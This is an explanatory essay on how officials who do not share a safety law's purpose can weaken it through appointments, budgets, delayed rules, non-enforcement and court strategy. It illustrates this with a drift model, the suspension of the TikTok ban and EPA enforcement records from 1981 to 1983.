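# Enforcement of AI safety laws by officials who do not share their purpose

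## How a safety law depends on the officials who carry it out

A safety law requires companies or public bodies to limit a hazard, such as smoke from a power station, a fault in a car or a leak from a reactor. Several American states and the European Union have recently passed such laws for artificial intelligence, some of them aimed at the companies that train the most capable models. A safety law does little until officials write detailed rules, hire inspectors, decide which violations to pursue and argue the government's side in court. *The Next Progressive State*, in the journal Democracy, outlines the textbook account, in which agency heads and expert civil servants do this work under the president, and courts check that they follow the law.

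The officials in that chain have enforcement discretion, the freedom to choose which violations to pursue and whether to pursue any. The most extreme use of it is non-enforcement, an announced or unannounced decision not to apply a law that remains in force. An official who dislikes a law, or does not care about it, can greatly weaken its effect this way without asking the legislature to repeal it. Scholars have studied the problem most closely in the American federal government, and most of the theory comes from there.

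### From appointment to court review

The president chooses the heads of federal agencies and the Senate confirms them, and candidates are not barred for opposing the programme they would run. In *Administrative Sabotage*, the legal scholar David Noll (2022) found no case in which a court had considered whether such opposition disqualified an agency head. A president can also weaken a programme by leaving the post empty, because many statutes give a power only to the head of the agency or to a quorum of its board. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, lost its quorum in 2017, and President Trump nominated no one for fourteen months.

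Presidents of both parties also fill gaps with acting officials, whom the Senate has not confirmed for the job. Acting secretaries filled cabinet posts on about 10 percent of days in the first Trump administration and over 7 percent under Biden, compared with less than 3 percent under each of the two presidents before them, according to the Center for Effective Government at the University of Chicago. Work can continue while an office is empty if its powers have been delegated to civil servants. Feinstein and Nou's *Strategic Subdelegation* counts nearly 1,600 recorded transfers of significant powers from political appointees to civil servants over forty years. Civil servants at the Food and Drug Administration approve new drugs under one such transfer. A vacancy therefore matters most where the law or the agency's own rules reserve the decision for a political appointee.

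Officials who oppose a safety law can also weaken it through budget and staff. The legislature sets the budget, but agency heads often decide how to divide it, and when Congress has granted a lump sum, courts presume that they may not review the division, as Matthew Lawrence explains in the Washington University Law Review. An unwilling head can cut the number of inspectors, move an office so that its specialists resign, or assign the remaining staff to other tasks. In *Structural Deregulation*, Freeman and Jacobs (2021) use the title phrase for actions that wear down an agency's staff, leadership, money, expertise and reputation. They point out that the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how federal agencies make decisions, exempts agency management and personnel matters from its rulemaking requirements. The damage can outlast the officials who caused it. After the agriculture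 secretary moved two of his department's offices, the House Appropriations Committee judged that the loss of institutional knowledge would take years to overcome.

Bednar (2025), in *Presidential Control and Administrative Capacity*, argues that a president who wants to make policy through an agency needs both control over it and a capable staff. A president who wants a law to lapse needs only control.

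Many safety statutes state a general duty and leave the detail to rulemaking, the procedure by which an agency turns that duty into binding rules. Until the rule exists, a company may have nothing definite to violate. An agency can therefore undermine the law by letting deadlines pass, proposing a weak limit, granting waivers one company at a time, or reading the text so narrowly that a whole class of activity falls outside it. The White House can also delay a rule. According to the Niskanen Center, no major rule since the Reagan administration has been able to take effect without approval from the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, a unit of the president's budget office. Openly repealing a rule is riskier than delaying one, because the agency usually has to publish its reasons, take comments and defend the repeal in court, whereas a delay gives a judge much less to examine.

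Inspection is hard to monitor from outside. Violations that nobody looks for go unrecorded, so a drop in recorded violations may mean that companies are behaving better or that inspectors have stopped visiting. When inspectors do find a violation, the agency can send a warning, settle for a sum the company treats as a running cost, or drop the case, and outsiders can seldom sue to make it do more. Officials can also threaten an inspection or withhold a licence to pressure a company in disputes that have nothing to do with safety.

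The last step is court review, where the government's lawyers may decline to defend the law or may join its challengers. The Trump Justice Department supported a constitutional challenge to the Affordable Care Act, the health insurance law of 2010. A district judge ruled for the challengers, and, as David Noll recounts, only a stay pending appeal kept the whole act in force until the Supreme Court reversed the ruling. A safety law also depends more on judges since *Loper Bright* (2024), in which the Supreme Court ended the deference courts had given to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes. *Working with Statutes*, a study based on how agencies work, objects that making sense of a statute so that it has effect is the core of an agency's competence.

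The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau went through most of these steps in a short time, while the statute that created it remained law. Congress created the bureau in 2010 to enforce eighteen consumer finance laws, and within five years it was returning an average of $43 million a week from financial companies to consumers. In late 2017 President Trump put Mick Mulvaney in charge, who as a congressman had sponsored a bill to abolish it. According to David Noll, Mulvaney declined to request money for the bureau, assigned political appointees to shadow its career chiefs, and rescinded, stayed or delayed major rules on payday loans, overdraft fees and student loan servicing. The bureau then backed a Supreme Court challenge to its own structure. Mulvaney said this was the nature of the business, since "elections do have consequences".

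### Indifference, hostility and honest disagreement

Three kinds of official can produce the same poor enforcement record, but the remedy depends on which kind is responsible. An indifferent official does not mind whether the law works and spends the effort elsewhere. A hostile one wants it to fail. One who honestly disagrees means to apply the law but understands its purpose differently from its supporters. More money may help with indifference, and a court ruling or a clearer text can settle a disagreement, but these measures will not usually overcome hostility.

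In David Noll's definition, an agency commits sabotage when it deliberately seeks to kill or nullify a programme that Congress has told it to administer. He gives the example of a tax agency ordered to audit ten thousand rich taxpayers a year. The agency is slacking if it does not do the audits, but it is sabotaging the programme if it also dismisses everyone who could do them, because its next head cannot simply start again. Noll distinguishes sabotage from regulatory capture, in which officials serve the regulated industry, because the industry may well want rules that keep out competitors. Freeman and Jacobs look mainly at conduct rather than intent, and they exclude ordinary policy differences and enforcement priorities, which should be expected to change between administrations.

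Intent is hard to prove because government lawyers can nearly always supply a technical reason for a budget cut or a delay, and courts presume that officials act properly. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), a dispute over adding a citizenship question to the census, the Supreme Court called inquiry into executive motives "a substantial intrusion" into another branch of government. The Court still took the unusual step of rejecting the government's stated reason as contrived.

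An observer who is not a judge can use more evidence. Public statements are the easiest to use, and Mulvaney's bill is a good example, though most officials are more careful. Observers can also compare programmes under the same leadership, since an indifferent official tends to neglect many of them, while a hostile one singles out a particular programme. Another sign is how an official responds when an obstacle is removed. An indifferent official who receives extra money will probably spend it on the programme, since refusing takes effort, while a hostile one turns it down or leaves it unspent. An official who honestly disagrees usually publishes their reasoning, sticks to it even when it requires more enforcement, and complies after losing in court. None of these signs is conclusive alone. For example, an official who sincerely believes that the whole government is too large may cut a safety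 agency along with everything else.

Sometimes the purpose of a law is genuinely disputed, and even courts disagree about it. Shah's *Statute-Focused Presidential Administration* (2022) opens with a power-plant policy that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued under President Obama and repealed under President Trump. The federal appeals court in Washington held that the repeal left power plants unlawfully under-regulated. The Supreme Court then reversed that decision and found that the Obama policy had gone beyond the statute. After that ruling, anyone who had seen the repeal as plain hostility to the law would have had to reconsider or argue that the Supreme Court was wrong.

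Part of the trouble is that a legislature has many members, who may not share one intention. Jorgensen and Shepsle note in *A Comment on the Positive Canons Project* that some scholars think the idea of legislative intent makes no sense. Enforcement may also be weak by design. According to Wikisum's notes, the political scientist Terry Moe argued that opponents of a law, when they have enough votes to demand concessions, ask for an agency structure that works badly. An official who inherits such an agency may look unwilling to enforce the law when the law's own design is the obstacle.

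### Bureaucratic drift and coalitional drift

Political scientists use two terms for this, neither of which depends on motive. Bureaucratic drift is the gap between what a legislature enacted and what the agency carrying it out does. Coalitional drift is the gap that opens when later elected officials no longer want what the enacting majority wanted. The account of bureaucratic drift owes most to Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast, who argued in 1987 that politicians use administrative procedures to keep agencies to the original bargain without watching them. In 1989 the three explained in *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* why correcting an agency afterwards often fails, even when everyone can see what it has done.

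Suppose a safety law's strictness is measured on a scale from 0 (no protection) to 10, and Congress enacted the law at 7. Elections have since changed who holds office, and the House now prefers 6, the Senate 7 and the president 3. Each prefers outcomes closer to its own number, and a new law needs the agreement of all three, leaving aside veto overrides. The agency prefers 2.

Suppose the agency lets practice slip to 3. The House and Senate would like to raise it again, but the president wants 3 and vetoes any stricter law, so the agency's choice stands. The same holds anywhere between 3 and 7, because any move within that range makes the House, the Senate or the president worse off.

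If the agency goes all the way to 2, it loses that protection. The president prefers 3, so he will now accept a new law as strict as 4, which is no further from his preference than 2 is. The outcome then falls somewhere between 3 and 4, depending on who bargains better. An agency that prefers 2 therefore does best to stop at 3.

| Strictness the agency applies | Position of the House, Senate and president | New law they can pass |
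|---|---|---|
| 7 | The Senate blocks anything looser, the House and president anything stricter | None |
| 5 | The president blocks anything stricter, the House and Senate anything looser | None |
| 3 | The president blocks anything stricter, and nobody wants anything looser | None |
| 2 | All three want it stricter, the president up to 4 at most | Between 3 and 4 |
| 0 | All three want it stricter, the president up to 6 at most | Between 3 and 6 |

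No row in the table ends with a return to 7, because the president would accept nothing above 6 even if the agency stopped enforcing the law altogether. The law is still at 7 on paper, but the agency enforces it at 3, a bureaucratic drift of four points. Coalitional drift made this possible, since one election widened the protected range from one point to four. If the president had also preferred 7, the range would have run only from 6 to 7, and an agency that went down to 3 would soon have faced a new law at 6 or above.

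The original model, by McCubbins and colleagues, is more complex than this example. Three legislators bargain over how much pollution to abate and how far the rules should favour established plants over new ones. A committee chair strikes a deal with one colleague. The agency then departs from it, and the chair's best available deal is now with the other colleague, so the first coalition never re-forms. McCubbins and colleagues admit that this result depends on playing the game only once, and repeated dealings could give Congress more leverage than the table suggests. They also note that the president is better placed than Congress to control an agency, because he can dismiss its head and issue orders without anyone's agreement. In the example, an agency that wanted 7 might still end at 3 because the president ordered it to.

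Courts can cause drift in the same way, and in either direction. The paper's main example is the Clean Air Act of 1970. Judges read it as requiring the EPA to keep clean areas from getting significantly dirtier, which the coalition that passed the law had arguably not foreseen. The paper concludes that Congress could not restore its original bargain afterwards.

Their remedy is to constrain the agency beforehand. Where legislators know exactly what they want, they can write it into the law. Where the facts change too quickly for that, they can make the agency give public notice and build a record of evidence, which gives the law's supporters time to object. They can also assign the burden of proof. A regulator who may keep a drug off the market until its maker proves it safe is in a much stronger position than one who must prove a chemical dangerous before acting.

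Murray Horn and Kenneth Shepsle replied, also in 1989, that protecting a law against one kind of drift can expose it to the other. An agency that answers closely to elected politicians will not depart from the law's aims on its own, but it will follow whoever wins the next election. Insulating the agency protects the original bargain from later politicians but leaves it in the hands of the staff. The procedures also may not work as the theory predicts. Neal Woods surveyed American state administrators and found that where regulatory analysis was required, especially cost-benefit tests, they perceived elected politicians as having less influence over rules. The survey measured only perceptions and covered only three procedures, so it weakens the theory but does not refute it.

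### The case for discretion

No agency can pursue every violation. An inspectorate with fifty staff and five thousand sites has to choose. If it were required to punish every breach, it would probably pursue paperwork errors, which are the easiest to prove. Circumstances also change while a statute stays the same. In a model presented at Caltech's Ulric B. and Evelyn L. Bray Seminar in Political Economy, delegation to a fairly autonomous agency, combined with supermajority rules in the legislature, can keep policy from eroding as conditions change. This matters for a law about a fast-changing technology, because a text that left officials no discretion might soon fail to cover the hazard it was written for.

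Voters who choose a new president expect something to change, and defenders of presidential control argue that a president, elected by the whole country, is more likely than officials or individual legislators to weigh the general public's preferences. *Tales From the Swamp*, a report from the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group that supports Trump's policies, illustrates the complaint about unelected staff with appointees' accounts of career employees resisting his first administration, though it acknowledges that most served diligently. Research that Grossmann (2024) presents in *How Bureaucrats deal with political chaos above* suggests the problem is smaller. Jaime Kucinskas found that resistance was limited and ineffectual, even among employees alarmed by the president's actions.

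David Noll answers the argument from elections by pointing out that Congress as a whole represents practically the same voters as the president, and that a statute has had to win over far more of their representatives than an executive order has. He accepts that law therefore lags behind opinion, but thinks stable rules justify the lag. His reply is strong against an official who sets out to end a programme but weaker against one who gives it lower priority. The argument from elections itself supports that distinction, because a later president who wants strict enforcement again can reverse a change in priorities with a memo, but may need most of a term to rebuild a dispersed staff. Freeman and Jacobs (2025) warned of this loss of capacity when they returned to their subject early in Trump's second term, in *President Trump's Campaign of 'Structural Deregulation'*.

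Officials can also over-enforce a law. Shah finds that presidents of both parties have stretched statutes as well as neglected them since the early 1990s. Under President Biden, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention extended a pandemic ban on evictions, and the Supreme Court blocked it because the public health statute did not give the agency that power. On the same scale as before, if Congress had enacted the law at 5, a zealous agency could have moved practice up to 7, and the Senate would have blocked any correction. By modern standards, officials are not always wrong to resist a law. David Noll concedes that nobody today would condemn a president who had undermined the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, though he regards such cases as extraordinary.

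Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, takes these worries furthest. He argues that statutes written for a particular technology, including AI, invite selective enforcement and capture by the largest companies, and that cumbersome procedures push agencies from open rulemaking towards informal guidance and pressure. He would rely instead on general law, such as liability for harm and fraud, which courts develop case by case. That would shift much of the power from regulators who may be hostile or overzealous to judges. But Congress may be just as unable to undo judges' readings of a law, as the Clean Air Act showed.

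## The TikTok law: a president declines to enforce a statute

President Trump openly suspended enforcement of the TikTok law, which makes the case easier to study than a quiet delay or a staff cut. Congress had barred American companies from carrying the Chinese-owned video app unless its owner sold it, and the Supreme Court had unanimously upheld the law. On his first day back in office, Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce it.

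### From the ban to the sale

President Biden signed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act on 24 April 2024. TikTok, which belonged to the Chinese company ByteDance, had about 170 million American users. Members of Congress feared that the Chinese government might manipulate what those users saw, or mine their data for blackmail and recruiting spies, as Chander (2026) explains in *How to Make Sense of Trump's TikTok Deal*. From 19 January 2025, the act barred app stores and hosting companies from distributing, maintaining or updating TikTok.

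ByteDance could lift the ban through a "qualified divestiture". The Justice Department's *Foreign Adversary Apps* page defines this as a sale that the president determines has ended foreign control and ruled out any continuing operational relationship. According to the CBS News report *Tech investors sue Trump administration, accusing it of violating TikTok ban* (2026), the president could also postpone the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if there was evidence of significant progress towards a sale.

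TikTok and ByteDance challenged the act and lost in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The Supreme Court then told the parties to concentrate on free speech, according to the Congressional Research Service's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland*. Two days before the deadline, the Court upheld the law in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), accepting that Congress had "well-supported national security concerns" (quoted in Bomboy, 2025, *Supreme Court allows TikTok ban to go into effect*). Biden, whose term ended the day after the deadline, said he would not enforce the law, according to Fitzhenry (2025), *Supreme Court Rebuffs Free Speech Defense in Upholding TikTok Divestment*.

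TikTok shut itself down when the law's deadline arrived. It began restoring service after Trump, still president-elect, promised several American companies that his Justice Department would not pursue them. On 20 January he signed Executive Order 14166, which suspended enforcement for 75 days. The order also directed the attorney general to send each provider a letter "stating that there has been no violation of the statute", as quoted in MuckRock's *Attorney General Letters Implementing Executive Order 14166*.

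The department sent its first letters on 30 January, but Apple and Google still kept TikTok out of their app stores. Apple wrote back on 8 February and Google on 10 February. Attorney General Pam Bondi answered both the next day. In her reply to each, headed *Enforcement of the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act* (2025), she went beyond promising not to sue and wrote that the department was "irrevocably relinquishing" any claims against the company for the period up to 5 April. TikTok returned to both stores on 13 February.

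Four more extensions followed. *Trump, Bondi sued over TikTok deal that allegedly 'subverted' congressional authority* (Fox Business, 2026) gives the lengths of the five as 75, 75, 90, 90 and 120 days. The last ran until 23 January 2026, so the suspension lasted just over a year, although the law allowed only one 90-day delay. Lawfare lists ten companies that received letters, including Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. The public learned the letters' contents only after the New York Times obtained them under the Freedom of Information Act, according to the ABA Journal's *AG Bondi cited this justification for Trump's power to ignore TikTok ban*.

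In letters of April 2025, the Justice Department argued that Article II of the Constitution makes the president responsible for national security and foreign policy, and that Trump had determined that an abrupt shutdown of TikTok would interfere with those duties. Bondi therefore read the act as not allowing such interference. The letters do not invoke the 90-day extension. Bondi had given the policy reason in February, writing that the president wanted to protect national security while keeping TikTok available to the millions of Americans who used it.

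That account deserves some weight, because Trump had tried to ban TikTok himself in 2020 and a sale needed China's consent as well as his own. A president who shared the law's purpose might honestly have wanted more time. But Congress had foreseen that negotiations might overrun and had decided how much extra time to allow. Trump could have asked Congress for more, but he delayed enforcement himself instead.

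The sale closed on 22 January 2026. CBS News reported in *TikTok finalizes deal to form new U.S. entity to avoid ban* (2026) that Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi firm MGX together took 45 percent of a new American company, other investors took about 35 percent, and ByteDance kept 19.9 percent, just under the legal ceiling of 20 percent. Vice President Vance had put the value at $14 billion. Chander compares this with a rival group's reported valuation of $20 billion for the American business even without its algorithm.

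Whether the sale satisfied the law is still in dispute. The act prohibits cooperation on the algorithm that chooses what each user sees. Critics say ByteDance still owns that algorithm and licenses it to the new company, which retrains it on American data. Jain writes in *Meta's TikTok Threat Just Became Bigger Than Oracle* that ByteDance also kept the operations that earn the revenue. The government treats the matter as settled. In July 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, concluded that the sale had also ended a separate ban on TikTok on federal devices. Several agencies have since opened accounts, BGR reported in *TikTok Unbanned On Government Phones Despite Security Concerns*. The House committee on China keeps asking about the algorithm. TikTok withdrew from a committee event in August and agreed to attend another on 15 December 2026,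 according to Kommersant's *The Information*, a Russian summary of an American news report.

### An $850 billion penalty

Congress had tried to make the law expensive to break. An app store or hosting company that kept serving a banned app risked a civil penalty of up to $5,000 for each American user who accessed, maintained or updated it, as the Congressional Research Service (2024) explained soon after the act passed. For 170 million users:

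$5,000 × 170,000,000 = $850,000,000,000

Each company would have been liable only for the users it served, but an app store that served half of TikTok's U.S. users would still have faced up to $425 billion in penalties.

A penalty's deterrent effect is roughly its size multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. A company serving all 170 million users would face an expected cost of $8.5 billion if it saw a one in a hundred chance of paying the maximum, and $85 million if it saw a one in ten thousand chance. If the company were certain that nobody would ever collect, the expected cost would be zero, even if Congress had set the penalty at $50,000 per user.

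The behaviour of Apple and Google fits this arithmetic. They kept TikTok out of their app stores for more than three weeks after the president had suspended enforcement, probably because they would not accept even a small chance of so large a penalty. They restored it within two days of receiving Bondi's waiver. The size of the penalty therefore gave the companies a reason to want a stronger assurance, but the attorney general could supply that assurance with a two-page letter.

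The assurance may not protect companies from a later administration. The government generally has five years to sue for a civil penalty, so a president who takes office in January 2029 could in principle still pursue companies for what they did in 2025. Bondi tried to rule that out in her letters to Apple and Google, basing the waiver on her control of the government's litigation and her authority to enter settlements that limit what later officials can do. But a settlement normally ends an existing dispute in return for something. These letters record nothing that the companies gave in exchange, and they gave up claims over conduct that had not yet happened. Even the president's power to pardon does not cover future offences.

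The companies would have another defence, because courts are reluctant to let the government punish people for conduct that the responsible official had told them was lawful. This may be why the letters declare that each company "has committed no violation", a much stronger statement than a promise not to sue. The April letters to Akamai, Amazon and Microsoft contain that declaration but no waiver, so those companies would have to rely on it.

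Promises of non-enforcement are usually more guarded. In 2013 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors to give low priority to most marijuana activity that state law allowed. Its memorandum said that it created no legal defence and that prosecutors could still bring cases. The federal ban stayed in force while the memorandum was in effect, and Attorney General Jeff Sessions withdrew the memorandum in January 2018.

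### Why nobody could readily compel enforcement

Only the attorney general can enforce the TikTok law. Unlike some statutes, it has no citizen-suit provision allowing private people to sue violators directly, and Bondi wrote in her April letters that the Justice Department would intervene in court to defend her exclusive authority. Anyone who wanted the law enforced would therefore have had to sue the government, and several Supreme Court decisions make such a suit difficult.

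The leading case on whether courts can review an agency's decision not to enforce a law is *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). Prisoners sentenced to death by lethal injection in Texas and Oklahoma asked the Food and Drug Administration to stop the states from using the drugs, arguing that the agency had approved them for medical treatment but never for executions. The agency refused. It doubted that it had jurisdiction and said it would decline to act even if it did. The Supreme Court ruled for the agency and held that courts should presume they may not review such a decision. An agency has to weigh whether a violation occurred, whether it can win, and where its limited staff will do the most good, and the Court thought judges were poorly placed to second-guess that. It also compared the decision to a prosecutor's choice not to bring charges.

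The presumption can be overcome if the statute gives the agency guidelines for using its enforcement powers. The Court left open whether it can also be overcome when an agency refuses to act solely because it believes it lacks jurisdiction, or when it adopts a general policy "so extreme as to amount to an abdication of its statutory responsibilities".

A challenger could attack the TikTok orders on three grounds. Under the act, the attorney general "shall" investigate potential violations and "shall" pursue enforcement if she finds one. Bondi also based her refusal on a reading of the law, which judges are well equipped to review, rather than on a shortage of staff. The abdication exception fits best, because the policy was explicit, covered every provider and applied to the app that Congress had named. The government could answer that each suspension was temporary, that the last one ended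 in a sale, and that courts often read "shall" in enforcement statutes as leaving officials some choice. The duty to pursue enforcement also begins only once the attorney general has found a violation, and Bondi declared in her letters that there was none.

*Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004) limits what courts can do when an agency fails to act. Conservation groups complained that the Bureau of Land Management was letting off-road vehicles damage land in Utah that Congress had told it to keep suitable for wilderness protection. The Court held that judges can compel only a discrete action that the law requires the agency to take, not a better effort to meet a broad goal. Under that test, a court probably could not order the government to "enforce the TikTok law", but it might be able to order an investigation into whether Apple broke it in March 2025. Even then, the court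 usually could not dictate the result, so an unwilling attorney general could investigate briefly and again find no violation. Courts have gone further where a statute leaves no choice, as in the orders to the nuclear regulator, and a statutory deadline makes a failure to act easier to prove.

A challenger also needs standing, which requires a concrete injury that the court can remedy. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), Texas and Louisiana challenged Biden administration guidelines that prioritised arresting suspected terrorists, dangerous criminals and recent border crossers. The states said federal law required many more arrests and they were paying for the shortfall. The Court held that they lacked standing because federal courts have traditionally not recognised an interest in whether the government arrests or prosecutes someone else. The majority said the answer might differ if Congress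 had authorised the suit, the executive had wholly abandoned its duty, or the policy also gave people legal benefits.

The TikTok orders look more vulnerable than the immigration guidelines on the last two points. The executive stopped enforcing the ban altogether, and the letters gave companies something close to legal immunity. But a plaintiff still has to show an injury to have standing. A foreign government's possible influence over a video feed harms the public at large, and courts seldom accept that kind of injury. A competitor that lost advertising revenue to TikTok would have a better claim. Google, which owns YouTube, is a competitor, but it was also one of the companies the letters protected.

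Two software engineers sued on 5 March 2026, bringing the question to the D.C. Circuit. One owns shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, and the other in Meta. A former ByteDance employee joined them in April. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Case* entry, they ask the court to declare the extensions and the approval of the sale unlawful, and to order the attorney general to investigate. They also allege, though no court has tested the claim, that Trump turned down a lawful bid worth $6 billion more because the bidders had not supported him financially.

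The government has asked the court to dismiss the case without deciding whether Trump broke the law. It argues that a fall in the value of Meta's shares is an injury to Meta, which is not a party, and that the employee lost their job because of decisions made by others. It also says the suit came too late, because challengers had 90 days from the last reviewable action, which it dates to 25 September 2025, so the deadline was in late December. The petitioners count from 22 January 2026, when Trump announced his approval of the completed deal, and they sued 42 days later. They also argue that they have standing because ByteDance is still receiving their data illegally.

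In April the D.C. Circuit accepted the amended petition in *Tan v. Trump* (2026) but declined to speed up the case. In July it left the motion to dismiss for the judges who will hear the whole dispute, and by mid-November the docket still showed no ruling. By then the case had been pending for more than eight months, twice as long as the longest of the five extensions, so a suit against any one extension would probably still have been undecided when that extension expired.

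The Constitution's Take Care Clause requires the president to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". In *Kendall v. United States* (1838), a postmaster general had refused to pay contractors what Congress had ordered, and the Supreme Court rejected the idea that this duty implies a power to forbid a law's execution. That reasoning seems to fit the TikTok orders closely, but an official told to pay a fixed sum has no discretion, whereas prosecutors normally have a good deal. Courts are also very reluctant to give orders to a president personally. In 2016 the Supreme Court asked for arguments on whether President Obama's plan to defer deportations violated the clause, but it split four to four and did not decide the question.

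Bondi's argument from Article II has one fairly close precedent. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), the Supreme Court let the president disregard a statute on how passports record a birth in Jerusalem, because only the president may decide which foreign governments to recognise. But the Court also warned that the executive is still subject to the ordinary control of Congress in foreign affairs. The TikTok law regulates what American companies may do for a foreign-owned business, and the Constitution gives Congress power over foreign commerce. Bondi's claim therefore looks weak, though the Court did not rule on it in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* and no court has since.

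Congress itself could hold hearings, withhold money or impeach, but each requires a majority willing to confront the president. Congress can seldom sue. When the House challenged the Obama administration's delay of a health insurance mandate, a federal judge ruled in 2015 that the House had no standing to bring that claim.

### Where priority-setting ends

Legal scholars argued about the limits of non-enforcement long before TikTok, mostly over Obama's immigration policies. Zachary Price, in *Enforcement Discretion and Executive Duty* (2014), accepts that the executive may decline to act in particular cases and that limited resources force it to set priorities. But he argues that, without permission from Congress, it may not license forbidden conduct in advance or exempt whole categories of offenders because it dislikes the policy. He notes that English kings had claimed a power to suspend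 statutes and to excuse people from obeying them, and that the American founders refused to give their president that power. Robert Delahunty and John Yoo, in *Dream On* (2013), are stricter, and argue that only a few excuses, such as a real shortage of money, can release the president from the duty to enforce the law.

Adam Cox and Cristina Rodríguez replied in *The President and Immigration Law Redux* (2015) that Congress has made far more people deportable than the government could ever deport, so the executive has to choose whom to pursue, with little guidance from the statutes. If the president does not set general rules, they argued, thousands of individual officers will make the choice inconsistently and out of sight. Leigh Osofsky similarly argues in *The Case for Categorical Nonenforcement* (2015) that a tax agency can be easier to hold to account if it announces which rules it will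 not enforce than if it silently neglects them.

These replies are persuasive where violations far outnumber officials, but they do little to justify the TikTok orders. The ban applied to a few large companies, and anyone could see whether the app was in their stores, so the department did not have to ration its staff. It also had no officers applying the law inconsistently. Osofsky's argument supports publishing the executive orders but counts against leaving the waivers in private letters.

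In 2014, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel reviewed Obama's immigration plans and advised that enforcement choices should reflect the agency's expertise, stay consistent with the policy behind the statute, avoid abdication and generally leave room for case-by-case decisions. The first criterion helps Trump, because judging how a ban might affect relations with China is part of a president's work. The others are harder to meet, because the orders exempted every provider in advance and continued long after the only delay Congress had authorised would have expired.

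Defenders of the TikTok orders can point to precedent. In 2013 the Obama administration announced that for a year it would not collect the Affordable Care Act's penalty on large employers that failed to offer health insurance, although the act had set the starting date. Officials called this transitional relief and said that employers needed time to prepare. Nicholas Bagley, a law professor who supported the act, concluded in 2014 that the delay appeared to exceed the executive's traditional discretion, and he worried that a later president hostile to a law could cite it as precedent. Obama wanted the insurance law to succeed, so his delay was not sabotage in David Noll's sense. But a rule that let presidents postpone only the laws they favour would require judges to decide what a president wants, which they have generally avoided. Under Price's test, a judge would instead decide whether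 the executive has excused a whole class of violations in advance, using only the orders and letters.

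## Pollution law under the EPA of 1981–1983 and of 2025–2026

Trump suspended the TikTok law in a published order, so nobody disputes that he did it. When an agency simply enforces less, its critics and defenders have to argue over statistics. The EPA has had two periods of reduced enforcement, under Anne Gorsuch from 1981 to 1983 and under Lee Zeldin since January 2025. Both took office promising to lighten regulation, and the main pollution statutes stayed almost unchanged in both periods.

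In an administrative case, the EPA's own staff issue an order or a fine, usually for a fairly simple violation. The agency refers serious violations to the Justice Department, whose lawyers file a complaint in federal court. Most of these lawsuits end in a consent decree, a settlement that a judge approves and can enforce. Judicial cases take longer, but they usually bring larger penalties and force companies to install better equipment.

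### Anne Gorsuch and the first decline

Ronald Reagan won the presidency in 1980 after campaigning against federal overreach. He chose Gorsuch, a 38-year-old corporate lawyer who had opposed environmental rules as a Colorado legislator, to run the EPA. The Environmental Data and Governance Initiative (EDGI), a research network critical of both Reagan's and Trump's environmental policies, describes her methods in *EPA Under Siege* (2023). She broke up the agency's enforcement office, and an executive order required new rules to pass a cost-benefit review at the president's budget office. According to The Daily Climate's *Profiles in Scourges*, she oversaw a 22 percent cut to the EPA's budget in less than two years.

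The EPA's historical counts track changes in its staff and cases. The federal fiscal year begins in October, so fiscal 1981 includes President Carter's last months in office.

| Fiscal year | EPA staff | Civil cases referred to the Justice Department | Administrative actions, all laws | Administrative actions, Clean Air Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 13,078 | 210 | 901 | 86 |
| 1981 | 12,667 | 118 | 1,107 | 112 |
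| 1982 | 11,402 | 112 | 864 | 21 |
| 1983 | 10,832 | 165 | 1,848 | 41 |
| 1984 | 11,420 | 251 | 3,124 | 141 |

Gorsuch maintained that she was getting the same protection for less money by handing work to the states and negotiating with companies instead of suing them. That policy was coherent and would reduce lawsuits, but it does not explain why administrative orders under the Clean Air Act also fell by four-fifths in fiscal 1982. An agency that had replaced lawsuits with quicker remedies should have issued more orders.

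The dispute that ended Gorsuch's tenure concerned Superfund, a December 1980 law that set up a $1.6 billion fund to clean up toxic waste sites and let the EPA recover the cost from polluters. By 1982 House committees suspected that officials were settling with companies for too little money and timing grants for political advantage. They demanded the files on individual sites. Reagan told Gorsuch to withhold some of them under executive privilege, the president's claim to keep certain internal papers confidential. She later said she had advised against this. In December 1982 the House voted 259 to 105 to hold her in contempt, with 55 Republicans voting in favor.

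The Justice Department sued the House instead of prosecuting Gorsuch, and a judge dismissed the suit in February 1983. Within days, Reagan fired Rita Lavelle, the head of the Superfund programme, and a jury later convicted her of lying to Congress. Gorsuch resigned on 9 March, and the White House agreed to release the papers.

Reagan then brought back William Ruckelshaus, who had been the agency's first head in 1970. Ruckelshaus replaced most of the senior appointees and told staff to keep public records of their dealings with outsiders. In fiscal 1984 the agency referred more cases to the Justice Department than it had in 1980, although it still had about 1,650 fewer employees. Even with Ruckelshaus in charge, Congress wrote default rules into the hazardous waste law in 1984 that would take effect if the EPA missed its deadlines.

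### What monthly data revealed about the staff

In *Principals, Bureaucrats, and Responsiveness in Clean Air Enforcements* (1988), the political scientist B. Dan Wood used data from 1977 to 1985 to examine how far Reagan had controlled the EPA. According to student notes on Wikisum, which carry a warning that nobody vouches for their accuracy, he tracked each month how often the EPA monitored air pollution and how often it acted against violators. He looked for shifts at three moments: Reagan's inauguration and the appointments that followed, the start of the reduced 1982 budget, and Gorsuch's resignation.

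Wood used Box-Tiao models, which separate the effect of a dated event from a series' ordinary ups and downs. The analyst first models how each month's figure depends on earlier months, and then tests whether the series changes after the event by more than that pattern would predict. In a common version, the effect builds up like this:

effect this month = δ × effect last month + ω

Here ω is the immediate change and δ, between 0 and 1, sets how gradually the rest follows. In a hypothetical budget cut with ω = −20 enforcement actions and δ = 0.5, activity is 20 actions below its expected level in the first month, 30 below in the second and 35 below in the third, and the shortfall approaches 40.

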